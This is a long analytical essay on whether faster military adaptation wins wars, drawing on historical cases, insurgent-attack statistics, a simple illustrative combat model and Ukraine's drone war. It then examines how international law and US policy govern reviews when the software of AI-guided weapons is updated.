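A force that adapts faster than its enemy can keep its weapons effective for more of the war. It may still lose, because battles also depend on numbers, supplies, terrain and allies. Researchers have looked for the effect of adaptation in past wars, in statistics on attacks and in mathematical models, and the war in Ukraine has given them much more to study. Very little of this evidence concerns software, and most of it shows only that a force adapted and did well or badly at around the same time.

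### Hoffman's four American wars

Hoffman's *Mars Adapting*, the source of the four-step learning cycle, covers the US Navy's submarines in the Pacific from 1941 to 1945, the Air Force in Korea, the Army in Vietnam and the Marines in Iraq. All four changed how they fought, but only the submarines were part of a clear victory.

The submarines started badly because their torpedoes ran too deep and often failed to explode, and many captains had trained for cautious attacks on warships. The Navy took almost two years to correct the torpedoes. It also replaced captains who sank too little, began attacking on the surface at night with radar, and sent boats out in groups. By the end of the war, submarines had sunk more than half of the merchant shipping that Japan lost. But the Navy also had far more submarines by 1944, codebreakers could often tell captains where convoys would be, and Japan was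 slow to protect its merchant ships. It is hard to say how much the new tactics would have achieved without these advantages.

The other cases are less encouraging. In Korea the Air Force had to relearn how to support ground troops, and the war ended close to where it had started. In Vietnam the Army learned to move infantry by helicopter and won most of its large battles, yet South Vietnam fell in 1975. This looks like single-loop learning, because the Army got better at killing enemy soldiers without working out whether that would win the war. Anbar, the Marines' main province in Iraq, became much calmer in 2007. The Marines had learned to work with local leaders, but Sunni tribes had also turned against al-Qaeda and more American troops had arrived.

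Hoffman mainly wanted to explain how institutions learn, so he did not need cases that would test whether learning wins wars. Other writers choose cases to make a point. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Adapt Innovate and Adapt Some More*, for example, uses three Navy cases to emphasize the importance of adaptability, and including a navy that adapted quickly and lost would do little to serve that aim.

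### The best learner of 1914–18

The First World War allows a fairer comparison because several armies faced the same problem in the same place. After trenches stopped movement on the Western Front, both sides changed their technology, tactics and organisation. NDU Press (2021) describes this as a race to adapt faster than the enemy.

In *Dying to Learn* (2021), the political scientist Michael Hunzeker compares the British, French and German armies and ranks the German army as the best learner. All three worked on similar ideas, such as small assault groups, close cooperation between infantry and artillery, and defence in depth, in which troops hold the front line thinly and counterattack from behind it. Hunzeker argues that the Germans went furthest because they let commanders at the front experiment with new methods, had people who could judge those methods independently and weed out the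 bad ones, and kept central control of training, which spread the rest.

Germany still lost the war. In March 1918 its troops used new assault methods to break through the British lines and advance up to about 40 miles, an enormous distance for that front. They then outran their supplies and lost many of their best soldiers. By the summer a million Americans were in France, while Germany was short of men and the Allied naval blockade had left its people short of food. The Allies had learned as well, and in August they attacked at Amiens with tanks, aircraft and artillery working closely together.

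Hunzeker's ranking is open to dispute, especially by historians who think the British army had caught up by 1918. If the ranking is right, the best learner can lose to enemies with more men and supplies. Learning may still have helped the German army, which might have lost sooner if it had learned more slowly.

### Navy pilots before and after Topgun

Unlike the other historical cases, American air combat over Vietnam includes a second force that did not make the same change. Between 1965 and 1968 the US Navy shot down about 2.4 North Vietnamese aircraft for each one it lost in air combat, a poor result for a force with modern fighters and missiles. The Navy had Captain Frank Ault investigate the causes, and in March 1969 it opened the Topgun school in California. Its instructors flew small aircraft that handled like the enemy's MiGs, and its graduates went back to teach their own squadrons.

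Heavy air fighting over North Vietnam stopped in late 1968. When it resumed in 1972, the Navy's exchange ratio rose to about 12.5 to 1. The US Air Force, which had no school like the Navy's yet, stayed at roughly 2 to 1. If better missiles or a weaker enemy had caused the whole improvement, the Air Force should have improved too.

But Ault's investigation also led to better care and testing of missiles, so Topgun was only one of several changes. The Navy and the Air Force also flew different routes, often met different types of MiG, got radar warnings from different places, and used different versions of the Sidewinder missile.

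The numbers are also small. A ratio of 12.5 to 1 could come from 25 victories and two losses. With so few losses, chance could produce that result even if the underlying ratio were only about 3 to 1, slightly better than 2.4 to 1.

Topgun is nonetheless some of the best evidence that learning can change the results of combat. The improvement took about three years to show, and the lesson spread through people instead of software. Air combat had only a limited effect on the fighting in South Vietnam, so the improvement didn't win the war.

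### A progress curve for insurgent attacks

Statistics on insurgent attacks provide many more cases. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, studied individual provinces in Afghanistan and Iraq. They counted a day as fatal if hostile action killed at least one coalition soldier in the province, then measured the gaps between fatal days. In many provinces, the gaps followed a progress curve, which factory managers use to describe how work speeds up with practice:

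T(n) = T(1) × n⁻ᵇ

T(1) is the gap in days between the first two fatal days, and T(n) is the nth gap. The exponent b measures how quickly attacks become more frequent. If b is 0, the gaps stay the same. If b is 0.5, they halve every time n quadruples, and if b is negative, they grow. In the provinces studied, b was scattered around 0.5.

Provinces with a longer first gap tended to have a larger b. When the researchers counted deaths from all hostile action in Afghanistan, the best-fitting line was

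b = 0.91 × log₁₀ T(1) − 1.25

Suppose the first two fatal days in a province are 100 days apart. The logarithm of 100 is 2, so b is 0.57. The tenth gap should be 100 × 10⁻⁰·⁵⁷, or about 27 days, and the hundredth about 7 days.

The researchers explain the curve as a race between insurgents and soldiers, and compare the insurgents to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In the simplest version, a coin toss decides whether the insurgents' lead grows or shrinks by one step. After n tosses, the lead is typically about √n steps from where it started. If attacks become more frequent as the lead grows, the gaps between them shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which makes b equal to 0.5. If the soldiers did not respond at all, the lead would grow steadily and b would be 1, while a perfect response would keep b at 0.

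However, the data contain dates of deaths and don't directly measure adaptation. The version by Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) in *Science* also covers terrorist groups worldwide. According to a passage from it quoted in the blog post *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my*, the theory bypasses changes in membership, technology, learning and skill. In Live Science's *Deadly Dance Between Taliban and U.S. Forces Mirrors Predator and Prey Evolution*, Brian Tivnan, one of the researchers, said, "We stop short of identifying what the causes and effects are."

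Chance could also explain part of the link between b and the first gap. An unusually long first gap tends to be followed by shorter ones even if nobody learns anything. The formula predicts that attacks slow down if the first gap is shorter than about 24 days. About half the provinces had too few fatal days for a useful curve. In Iraq, the gaps generally began to lengthen around the time of the American troop surge.

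### Learning or growth

A group can attack more often without getting better at it. Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, found a similar acceleration in attacks by 910 organisations between 1968 and 2008, but they attribute it mainly to growth. Attacks attract recruits, who form new cells that carry out more attacks. If each cell needs 60 days to prepare an attack, six cells working separately will carry out one every ten days on average, although none has become faster.

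In Clauset and Gleditsch's simulation, growth alone made the gap between attacks shrink in proportion to 1 ÷ n. The real attacks fitted this pattern well, with an exponent of about 1.0. Larger groups also attacked more often, and attacks did not become deadlier as groups gained experience. Clauset and Gleditsch conclude that learning mattered less than size.

Their evidence is also incomplete. They had only rough estimates of each group's maximum size, so they could not track whether individual groups grew and sped up at the same time, as some may have.

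*Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) finds that the same kind of curve describes the time between American drone strikes on opponents who had no air defences and could do little to stop them. It links the escalation to feedback in which investment increases the resources for more strikes. The opponents did adapt somewhat, and seem to have used vehicles less after attacks on vehicles peaked in 2011.

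Even if learning did cause the curve, insurgents can attack frequently without winning. The curve fits provinces in both Afghanistan, where the Taliban eventually took power, and Iraq, where the insurgents did not.

### How a faster force could beat a larger one

Unlike a real war, a mathematical model can hold everything except the speed of adaptation constant. In their Hudson Institute report of March 2026, Clark and colleagues state that a force which adapts faster over repeated engagements "can decisively defeat one with superior firepower and equipment". They say they demonstrate this analytically, but the report's summary gives the result without the model's assumptions. The following model is invented, not theirs, and shows how such a result can arise.

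Each side's weapons hit 70 per cent of the time until the enemy finds a countermeasure, and 10 per cent from then until their own side responds, the same figures as in the earlier example of two camouflage nets. If the smaller force responds to any enemy change in 10 days and the larger one takes 30, the smaller force's hit rate averages 55 per cent and the larger one's 25 per cent.

The model also needs a rule for predicting the winner from hit rates. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed one during the First World War. If every unit can fire at any enemy unit, a force's fighting strength is its hit rate multiplied by the square of its numbers. The numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. A smaller force with a hit rate of 55 per cent therefore beats an enemy with a hit rate of 25 per cent as long as the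 enemy is less than √(55 ÷ 25), or about 1.5, times its size.

| Smaller force's response time (larger force: 30 days) | Smaller force's hit rate | Larger force's hit rate | Largest enemy it can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 40% | 40% | 1.0 times its size |
| 15 days | 50% | 30% | 1.3 times |
| 10 days | 55% | 25% | 1.5 times |
| 5 days | 61% | 19% | 1.8 times |
| 1 day | 68% | 12% | 2.4 times |

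In the model, a force of 1,000 with a response time of 10 days would defeat a force of 1,400 with a response time of 30 days, and would have about 330 units left. If both sides adapted equally fast, the larger force would win with about 980 left. This supports the claim that faster adaptation can beat superior numbers, but in the model even a force that responded instantly could not beat an enemy more than about 2.6 times its size.

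These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If weaker countermeasures let a countered weapon hit 50 per cent of the time, the force with the 10-day response could beat an enemy at most 1.09 times its size. If the larger force started with 1,600 units instead of 1,400, it would win with 600 left. But if units fought one against one, a force's strength would be proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, and the faster force could beat an enemy up to 2.2 times its size.

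The model also assumes that every change works, requires no resources and can't be copied. A faulty update or an enemy who learns to respond faster would shrink the advantage. The Dupuy Institute warns in its criticism of combat modelling that very little is known from real data about how combat works, which makes it hard to choose between such assumptions.

### The origins of the Hudson argument

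Clark explained how the project began in *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, an episode of From the Crow's Nest, a podcast for electronic-warfare specialists. The team wanted to know how Ukraine had held out against a much larger enemy, and concluded that Ukraine had adapted faster. They then worked with DARPA on what this meant for American investment. DARPA's involvement shows official interest in the idea but is not an independent check of the model. Ukraine is also a weak test of the model, because the idea came from Ukraine's experience.

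On the podcast, Clark made a more cautious claim than the report's summary does. He said the war had become a stalemate partly because Russia had also started to adapt. He also thinks decisive results are now hard to achieve because so many countries and groups have access to similar technology. His example was Iran, which could still close the Strait of Hormuz after weeks of American strikes on thousands of targets. On this view, adaptation helps a weaker side avoid defeat but may not help either side win.

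### Ryan's assessment of Ukraine

Mick Ryan asked in 2025 whether adaptation had made the Ukrainian and Russian armed forces more effective. He uses the historians Allan Millett and Williamson Murray's definition of military effectiveness as the process of converting resources into fighting power. He warns that adaptation is not the same as effectiveness, since some new ideas are bad and good ones can be hard to spread.

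In his report for the Special Competitive Studies Project, Ryan concludes that adaptation increased Ukraine's effectiveness more than Russia's, but he calls this answer interim because the war was still going on. Russia had built a much larger army than it had in 2022, but its casualties were two to four times Ukraine's, depending on the data. It held about 7 per cent of Ukraine before the full-scale invasion and had taken only another 12 per cent since.

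The casualty ratio is less favourable to Ukraine than it looks. Russia has nearly four times as many people, so if it loses twice as many soldiers, it loses only about half as large a share of its population. If it loses four times as many, the shares are about equal. Attackers also often lose more soldiers than well-prepared defenders, so part of the difference may come from which side was attacking.

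Territory is also a slow measure of effectiveness. An army can weaken its enemy for months before the front moves, and it can gain ground while taking losses it can't sustain.

Ryan gives one example of adaptation that largely failed. In April 2024 Iran attacked Israel with 170 drones, 120 ballistic missiles and 30 cruise missiles. Iran had learned from the war in Ukraine, and the combination resembled Russia's attacks there. Israel was well prepared, and with its allies it stopped most of the drones and missiles.

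North Korean troops adapted quickly and did better afterward. When they first fought the Ukrainians in Russia's Kursk region in late 2024, they attacked in large groups with little artillery or drone support and suffered heavy casualties. By February 2025 they had changed their formations and were working more closely with drones, artillery and the Russians. Even so, an estimated 4,000 of them had been killed or wounded by mid-2025.

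### The Black Sea

Ukraine had almost no navy but still drove back Russia's much stronger one. Its uncrewed boats damaged or destroyed at least 15 Russian vessels, according to Ryan, and also hit helicopters and fighter aircraft. Ukraine took control of the western Black Sea and could export goods by ship again. Clark and colleagues treat this campaign as an early form of the rapid adaptation they recommend.

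Ukraine's naval campaign against Russia may be the war's best case that faster adaptation wins. Ukraine, the weaker side at sea, changed its boats repeatedly and Russia failed to keep up. The result had obvious military and economic value.

Missiles and the closure of the straits into the Black Sea also contributed to Ukraine's success against the Russian fleet. Ukraine sank the fleet's flagship, the cruiser *Moskva*, with anti-ship missiles in April 2022, and later struck ships and a headquarters in Crimea with missiles supplied by Britain and France. Turkey closed the straits to Russian and Ukrainian warships, which kept Russia from replacing its losses with large ships from elsewhere. On land, Russia could send replacements throughout the war. In the invented model, 200 extra units were enough to reverse the result.

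The software's share of the success is also unclear. Ukrainian teams changed the boats' hulls, explosives and weapons as well as their autonomy, and an anti-aircraft missile makes a boat more dangerous to helicopters even without a software update.

### Lancet strikes and AI-guided drones

Russia's Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle while it waits for a target and then dive onto it. Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published in the US Army War College journal *Parameters*, that sanctions and shortages forced Russia to build cheap weapons quickly and improve them in combat. When operators report a problem such as too little range, the Lancet's manufacturer responds within weeks. Upgrades have included better antennas, stronger warheads and clearer video.

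Open-source trackers counted roughly 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, and Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 per cent. At $30,000 to $35,000 each, 2,800 Lancets would cost $84 million to $98 million, about as much as three American Reaper drones. At the claimed rate, each hit would cost about $39,000 to $45,000, and some targets were worth millions. These sums exclude the reconnaissance drones that often find the targets.

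The 77.7 per cent hit rate is probably too high, because Russia has reason to publish its successes and trackers can count only the strikes they learn about. At that rate, 2,800 strikes would include about 2,180 hits. If another 1,000 Lancets had missed without leaving a public record, the true rate would be 57 per cent. A vehicle that is hit may also be repairable.

Even if the hit rate is correct, it doesn't show how much adaptation contributed. Nobody has published the rate for each version of the Lancet, so a reader can't tell whether the upgrades raised it or kept it from falling as Ukraine put up nets and decoys. Ruzic also has no comparable data on a Western weapon that changed more slowly under the same conditions. The Lancet figures are much stronger evidence that cheap drones can destroy expensive equipment than they are for his broader claim about constraints.

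In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research organisation, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous guidance raises the success rate of small attack drones from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. A crew would then need one or two drones for a hit instead of five to ten. Most of the gain comes from the last part of the flight, where jamming or terrain often cuts the pilot's radio link.

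This is evidence for putting AI on the drone, but not for updating it, since a model that never changed could produce the same gain until the enemy found a countermeasure.

Ukrainian forces had flown the Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, on more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025 and on thousands since, according to Ruzic. Russian specialists who examined captured Bumblebees praised the components and expected the technology to prove effective. Their assessment is useful because it comes from an enemy, but it is an opinion about the design, and Ruzic does not give a hit rate.

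### Mass, industry and foreign aid

Russia's capture of Avdiivka in early 2024 shows that mass can defeat a more adaptive opponent. Bolton and Nagl write in *Innovation and Adaptation* that the Russians won because they were willing to use far more troops and accept far higher casualties. The Ukrainians adapted their defence to save as many of their soldiers as they could, but still lost the town. Over the whole of 2024, Russia lost more than 5,000 tanks and infantry vehicles while taking about 4,100 square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine.

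Ukraine's offensive into Kursk in August 2024 showed both the benefits and the limits of adaptation. The army had studied its failed 2023 counteroffensive, and this time used deception, electronic warfare and large numbers of drones together to surprise the Russians. It broke through quickly but could not hold the ground.

An enemy can overcome better defensive software by producing more weapons. Suppose air defences stop 80 per cent of 1,000 attack drones, so 200 get through. If the enemy then sends 4,000 drones, the defenders must stop 95 per cent of them to let only 200 through. Russia launched between 3,000 and 5,000 drones a month at Ukraine in 2025, according to Ryan. Both sides planned to build millions of drones that year.

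However, CSIS's *Out-Adapting the Enemy* points out that an army which learns to recognise only one signature, such as the heat of a tank, can't detect its targets when the enemy masks that signature. Buying more of the same sensor would not help. Mass and adaptation may therefore work best together, since good ideas keep a force's drones useful, but it needs enough drones to use those ideas widely.

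Foreign aid is harder to separate from adaptation, because it can increase both an army's strength and the speed at which it adapts. Western countries gave Ukraine missiles, ammunition and money. More than 40 foreign firms were producing weapons there by the end of 2024, according to Ryan, and Ruzic reports that German contractors send software updates directly to the war based on feedback from combat. When a Ukrainian brigade with foreign equipment does well, the equipment, the updates or both may be responsible. Russia has also had help from China, Iran and North Korea.

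### Whether adaptation causes success or follows from danger

Forces often adapt because they are losing. *Military Adaptation in War* (Murray, 2009) found that most military organisations try to impose their pre-war ideas on the war they are fighting, and change only after great losses. *I Saw Ukraine's Rapid Adaptation Cycle in Action* (Hoagland, 2026) attributes Ukraine's rapid learning to the daily need to survive. Bolton and Nagl likewise write that when Ukraine lacked enough artillery, armed drones were its main means of wearing down the enemy.

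If armies change most when they are in trouble, adaptation can look less useful than it is. A simple comparison could find that the armies that adapt most also lose most, just as people who take medicine are sicker on average than people who don't.

Success can also make adaptation easier, which biases a comparison the other way. An army that holds the battlefield can recover its damaged drones, examine the enemy's wrecks and find out what its own strikes hit. A retreating army loses much of this evidence, and it also loses experienced crews, along with their knowledge of what went wrong. If the winning army later has better software, that may be partly because it won.

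Researchers could reduce these problems by looking at which change came first, but timing alone doesn't show what caused the outcome. A brigade might receive both a new model and extra ammunition because headquarters expects an attack. If the brigade then holds its position, the model will appear to have helped even if only the ammunition did.

### What would isolate the effect of updates

None of these studies, models or wartime figures isolates the effect of automated updates on success in battle. Project AMMO measured how quickly the US Navy could change a model, but did not show that the change improved results in battle. Ukraine's air defences come closer to a test. According to Ryan, their automated system records data and actions during attacks, and analysts travel between command posts to gather lessons, which go into each software update. But people still choose the lessons, and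 the defences also received new interceptors, sensors and crews. Ryan does not compare sites that had an update with similar sites that were still waiting for it.

A staged release could provide that comparison if headquarters chose at random which brigades got the new model first and supplied all the brigades equally. The brigades would also have to be far enough apart that a success by one did not help its neighbour. Testing automation itself would require giving some brigades updates that a program produced and released, and others updates that engineers prepared by hand.

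Battles are too rare for victories to be a practical measure. Showing that an update raised the chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent would take about 385 independent battles in each group, under the same conventions used to compare hit rates. Measuring hits per launch, losses per week or the number of supply trucks that reach the enemy's front line would give an answer much sooner.

A large gain in one of these measures may still have a small effect on the whole battle. Drones cause more than 60 per cent of losses among front-line systems in Ukraine, according to Bolton and Nagl. Suppose that a quarter of those losses come from drones with a recognition model, and that an update raises their hit rate from 50 to 60 per cent, a gain of one-fifth. Total enemy losses would then rise by

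0.60 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 3 per cent

An army would welcome this gain, especially if it required only a software release. But an observer at the front would be unlikely to notice it, because the weather or a delivery of shells can change losses much more from one week to the next.

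## What law and policy require when a weapon's software changes

Law or policy may bar a brigade from using an update, even one that would raise its hit rate. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) describes three kinds of check that a change to a weapon's software can lead to in the United States. In a legal review, lawyers determine whether the weapon could be used lawfully. Testing establishes what it can and can't do. For some autonomous weapons, senior officials also decide whether the design satisfies Pentagon policy. It is often unclear how big a change has to be before the lawyers and officials must review the weapon again.

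### Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain, Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. The United States is not, but it has reviewed the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

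Reviewers consider how a force expects to use the weapon, since almost any weapon can be misused. For an attack drone, they mainly need to know whether crews can direct it at military targets and keep it away from civilians. In the invented regression test described earlier, the old model reported 4 per cent of hay wagons as vehicles and the new one reported 40 per cent. A lawyer who approved the drone based on the old model's figure might not approve it with the new model.

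Each state organises its own reviews, and no international body checks them. Article 36 doesn't define "new" or mention modifications. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, tried to fill this gap in a 2006 guide. The guide advises states to review an existing weapon when a modification alters its function, and to review a weapon again if it is modified after passing its review. It isn't binding, but if a force followed it literally, every retrained model would need another legal review.

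A more workable standard is whether the change could alter the lawyers' original answer, but a description of the update isn't enough to determine that. In the hay wagon example, the engineers meant only to help the drone find trucks under nets, and the new danger to farmers appeared in the test results. A force using this standard has to test every update before deciding which ones need legal review.

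### Three changes to one drone

Suppose a technician lowers the drone's reporting level from 50 to 25 per cent. Out of 1,000 civilian vehicles, the model reported 10 as military at the old level and 80 at the new one. If an operator checks every alert and chooses the target, they have 70 more mistakes to reject. If the drone chooses its own targets, it could attack 80 civilian vehicles instead of 10. Lawyers could approve a range of levels in advance, as West and colleagues propose for settings in general, provided testers had measured the errors across the whole range.

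Retraining the model on new vehicles is more serious. If the enemy starts moving soldiers in pickup trucks, engineers might teach the drone to recognise pickups, which farmers also drive. The drone's camera, warhead and code stay the same, but it now looks for a type of target that is much harder to tell from civilian property. There is a strong case for a new legal review. The case is less clear if the drone is retrained to find the same army trucks under a different camouflage net, and the decision should depend on what tests show about civilian objects.

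When a weapon's software keeps learning in use, lawyers have no fixed version to review. They could instead review the learning process and its limits. For example, the limits might allow the software to adjust to fog but not to add a type of target. Engineers would then have to show that no sequence of permitted changes could make the weapon unlawful to use, which is much harder than testing one model.

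Some learning during use is easier to approve, such as when a video tracker builds a temporary picture of the vehicle it is following. If the operator chose that vehicle and the tracker can't switch to another, lawyers can review the tracker once, as an ordinary function of the weapon.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains the most detailed public rules on modified weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times.

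A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved before. The modified weapon is compared with the approved weapon rather than the previous update, so small changes can add up to a substantial one.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) objects that the directive doesn't define a "substantial" update or say how often to re-evaluate a model that is retrained or keeps learning. The word "algorithms" is also ambiguous. One engineer could argue that retraining doesn't change the algorithm, because the drone runs the same program with different weights. Another could argue that the weights are the most important part of the algorithm, because they determine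 what the drone attacks.

Many weapons don't need the senior review. If the operator picks the truck and the software only steers towards it, the brigade's drone is semi-autonomous under the directive and therefore exempt. Some supervised defences are also exempt, such as those that protect staffed bases from missile salvos. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that aren't weapons, so it wouldn't cover unarmed mine-hunting drones like those in Project AMMO, or a chatbot that helps a headquarters plan an attack.

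Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on a setting. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons could choose and attack targets alone, but armed forces require an operator to make the final decision. If an update removed this step, a weapon that had been exempt from the senior review might need it, even if the recognition model stayed the same. The directive makes senior commanders responsible for ensuring that no one makes such a change without approval.

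Testing rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any change must go through "appropriate" testing to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse. Testers should use automated tools where they can. They must also look for new operating states, such as a mode in which a drone keeps searching after losing its radio link. If the way the system moves between states changes, they may have to retest the whole system.

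Retraining a recognition model may add no new states. The drone would still search, track and dive in the same order, even if it now sometimes mistook a hay wagon for a truck. The directive doesn't define "critical safety features", so a tester could decide that the term covers the self-destruct timer but not the ability to tell wagons from trucks. That would be a poor reading, since the directive's stated aim is to prevent unintended engagements, but a clearer text would rule it out.

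The table applies these rules to a drone that chooses its own targets and has already passed a senior review. The middle column is an interpretation, because the Pentagon has published no rulings on such cases.

| Change | New senior review? | Problem for testers |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting level moves within the approved range | Probably not | Errors may rise sharply near the end of the range |
| Retraining on army trucks under a new net | Unclear, since the targets are the same but the countermeasure is new | The model may get worse on civilian objects |
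| Retraining to add pickup trucks | Probably, since there is a new type of target | Military and civilian pickups look alike |
| Learning during flight | Unclear, since no single update marks the change | The version that attacks may never have been tested |

The directive also encourages fast updating. Before fielding, officials must confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't cover the testing rules or the separate requirement for legal reviews of modified weapons.

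These rules may be about to change. The 2023 text replaced the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which the Pentagon had amended in 2017. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline had passed by the end of September. A new version may exist, but none has been publicly reported, so the 2023 text is the best guide available. Congress could also act, since a Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

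### International commitments, British guidance and the Red Cross

The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy deals with learning systems directly. The first version, from February 2023, called for a monitoring process for "self-learning or continuously updating" military AI. The November 2023 revision asks states to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded, and gives monitoring as one way to do it. The revised wording is slightly stronger, because a state could monitor a model without fixing its faults.

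More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but it isn't legally binding. Neither the declaration nor the American directive defines "critical safety features." Monitoring works best for a model that changes between missions, because engineers can withdraw a bad version. But if a drone learns something false in flight, engineers may find out only after it has attacked.

The Ministry of Defence published Britain's guidance, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout its life, so the ministry's responsibilities continue after approval for first use, and it makes senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider the British guidance a stronger foundation than the American directive because it proposes certification, outside audits and limits on what AI may decide. But they note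 that it doesn't settle how to validate a model that adapts and isn't binding regulation.

The ICRC would go further. In 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It has long warned that learning during use makes a weapon less predictable, because its behaviour can change after testing. A drone that could learn new types of target on its own would be very unlikely to meet the ICRC's standard. A model that engineers retrain and test between missions might meet it, though a force would need to know the new version's errors as well as it knew the old one's.

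### The UN talks after November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Decisions need consensus, so one country can block an agreement. During one week of talks in March 2026, the number of states in favour of negotiations based on a draft text rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

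Before the convention's review conference that November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. The United States and Russia were expected to oppose binding rules, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026). KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The agreement leaves open whether the accord would be legally binding.

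The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts known as the GGE on LAWS, describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and "technological components" that can identify, select and engage a target. A recognition model would be one of those components. But the description doesn't settle whether replacing the model creates a new weapon, and the experts agreed that no part of the text was final until all of it was.

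Predictability was also in dispute. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, before the March session some participants complained that the draft no longer included earlier agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, and one delegation wanted to ban unpredictable systems. The closest earlier agreement is a set of guiding principles from 2019, under which states should consider human responsibility across a weapon's life cycle. That includes the period after an update, but the principles don't specify when a state must repeat its review.

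In 2018, China proposed a definition of lethal autonomous weapons with five features, one of which was the ability to learn by itself and expand its functions beyond human expectations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that such a definition excludes most weapons already in use or likely to appear soon. A drone that engineers retrain every week would fall outside it, however much the drone's targets changed.

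### Two proposals for better rules

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want rules that depend on how a weapon behaves. They would require closer oversight when a system cannot work without machine learning and uses it to help decide on lethal force, even if the system only advises a person. This would cover some planning tools that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. They also want states to develop shared tests through a voluntary group that would keep revising its standards. These would include tests of how a model performs in unfamiliar surroundings.

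The paper's reasoning applies well to the update loop. If engineers keep adjusting a model to one front, it may improve there while getting worse in places where nobody has tested it. A force that retrained its drones all winter in eastern Ukraine should therefore test them again before sending them to a desert. But the paper doesn't specify how large a change should trigger a new test either, and leaves that to the proposed group.

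In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) focus more on who authorised a system's actions. They argue that existing security software can confirm that an AI agent has permission to use a computer, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had the authority to let it act. They propose registering AI systems as legal objects linked to identified people or organisations. Software would check each action against legal instructions attached to the system, and the authority to act could be revoked. Their definition of an AI agent includes drones and autonomous weapons.

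A force could apply this idea to individual software versions. It might approve version 7 to attack army trucks in one sector until the end of the month. If a crew loaded version 8 before anyone had approved it, the drone would find no matching entry in the register and would not arm. The register would also show who approved each version, which investigators would need to know after a mistaken strike.

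Such a register would be harder to run at the front than in an office. A jammed drone can't check whether headquarters has revoked its authority, so it would need a stored permission with an expiry date. If that permission lasted a week, a dangerous version could keep flying for up to a week after headquarters withdrew its authority. A drone that learned in flight would stop matching its registered version after the first change, and would have to stop attacking unless the register also covered the changes the drone was allowed to make.

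Registration, like a digital signature, can't show that a model is safe. The tests that Simmons-Edler and colleagues want could catch a dangerous version, and the register could stop a crew from flying one that hadn't passed them. Wood and Hamilton suggest the simpler step of placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that review runs alongside development.

### Who answers for an unreviewed version

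Suppose lawyers reviewed version 7 of a drone's software, but a crew flew the drone with version 8 and it killed a farmer. The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever officer or engineer released the software. If the state is a party to the Protocol and version 8 was different enough to count as a new weapon, it also broke Article 36 by skipping the review, even if version 8 had never hurt anyone.

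The strike itself may still have been lawful. The law of war requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, but not every mistake is a violation. Using an unreviewed version would be evidence that the force had not done enough, especially if a regression test would have revealed the problem.

Holding an individual criminally responsible is harder. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, and some courts have accepted recklessness as sufficient intent, but an operator who honestly believed the wagon was a truck would probably not be guilty. Commanders can be responsible for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish, but this rule doesn't apply if no subordinate committed a crime. The commander or the engineer who released version 8 could still face discipline for breaking military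 rules.

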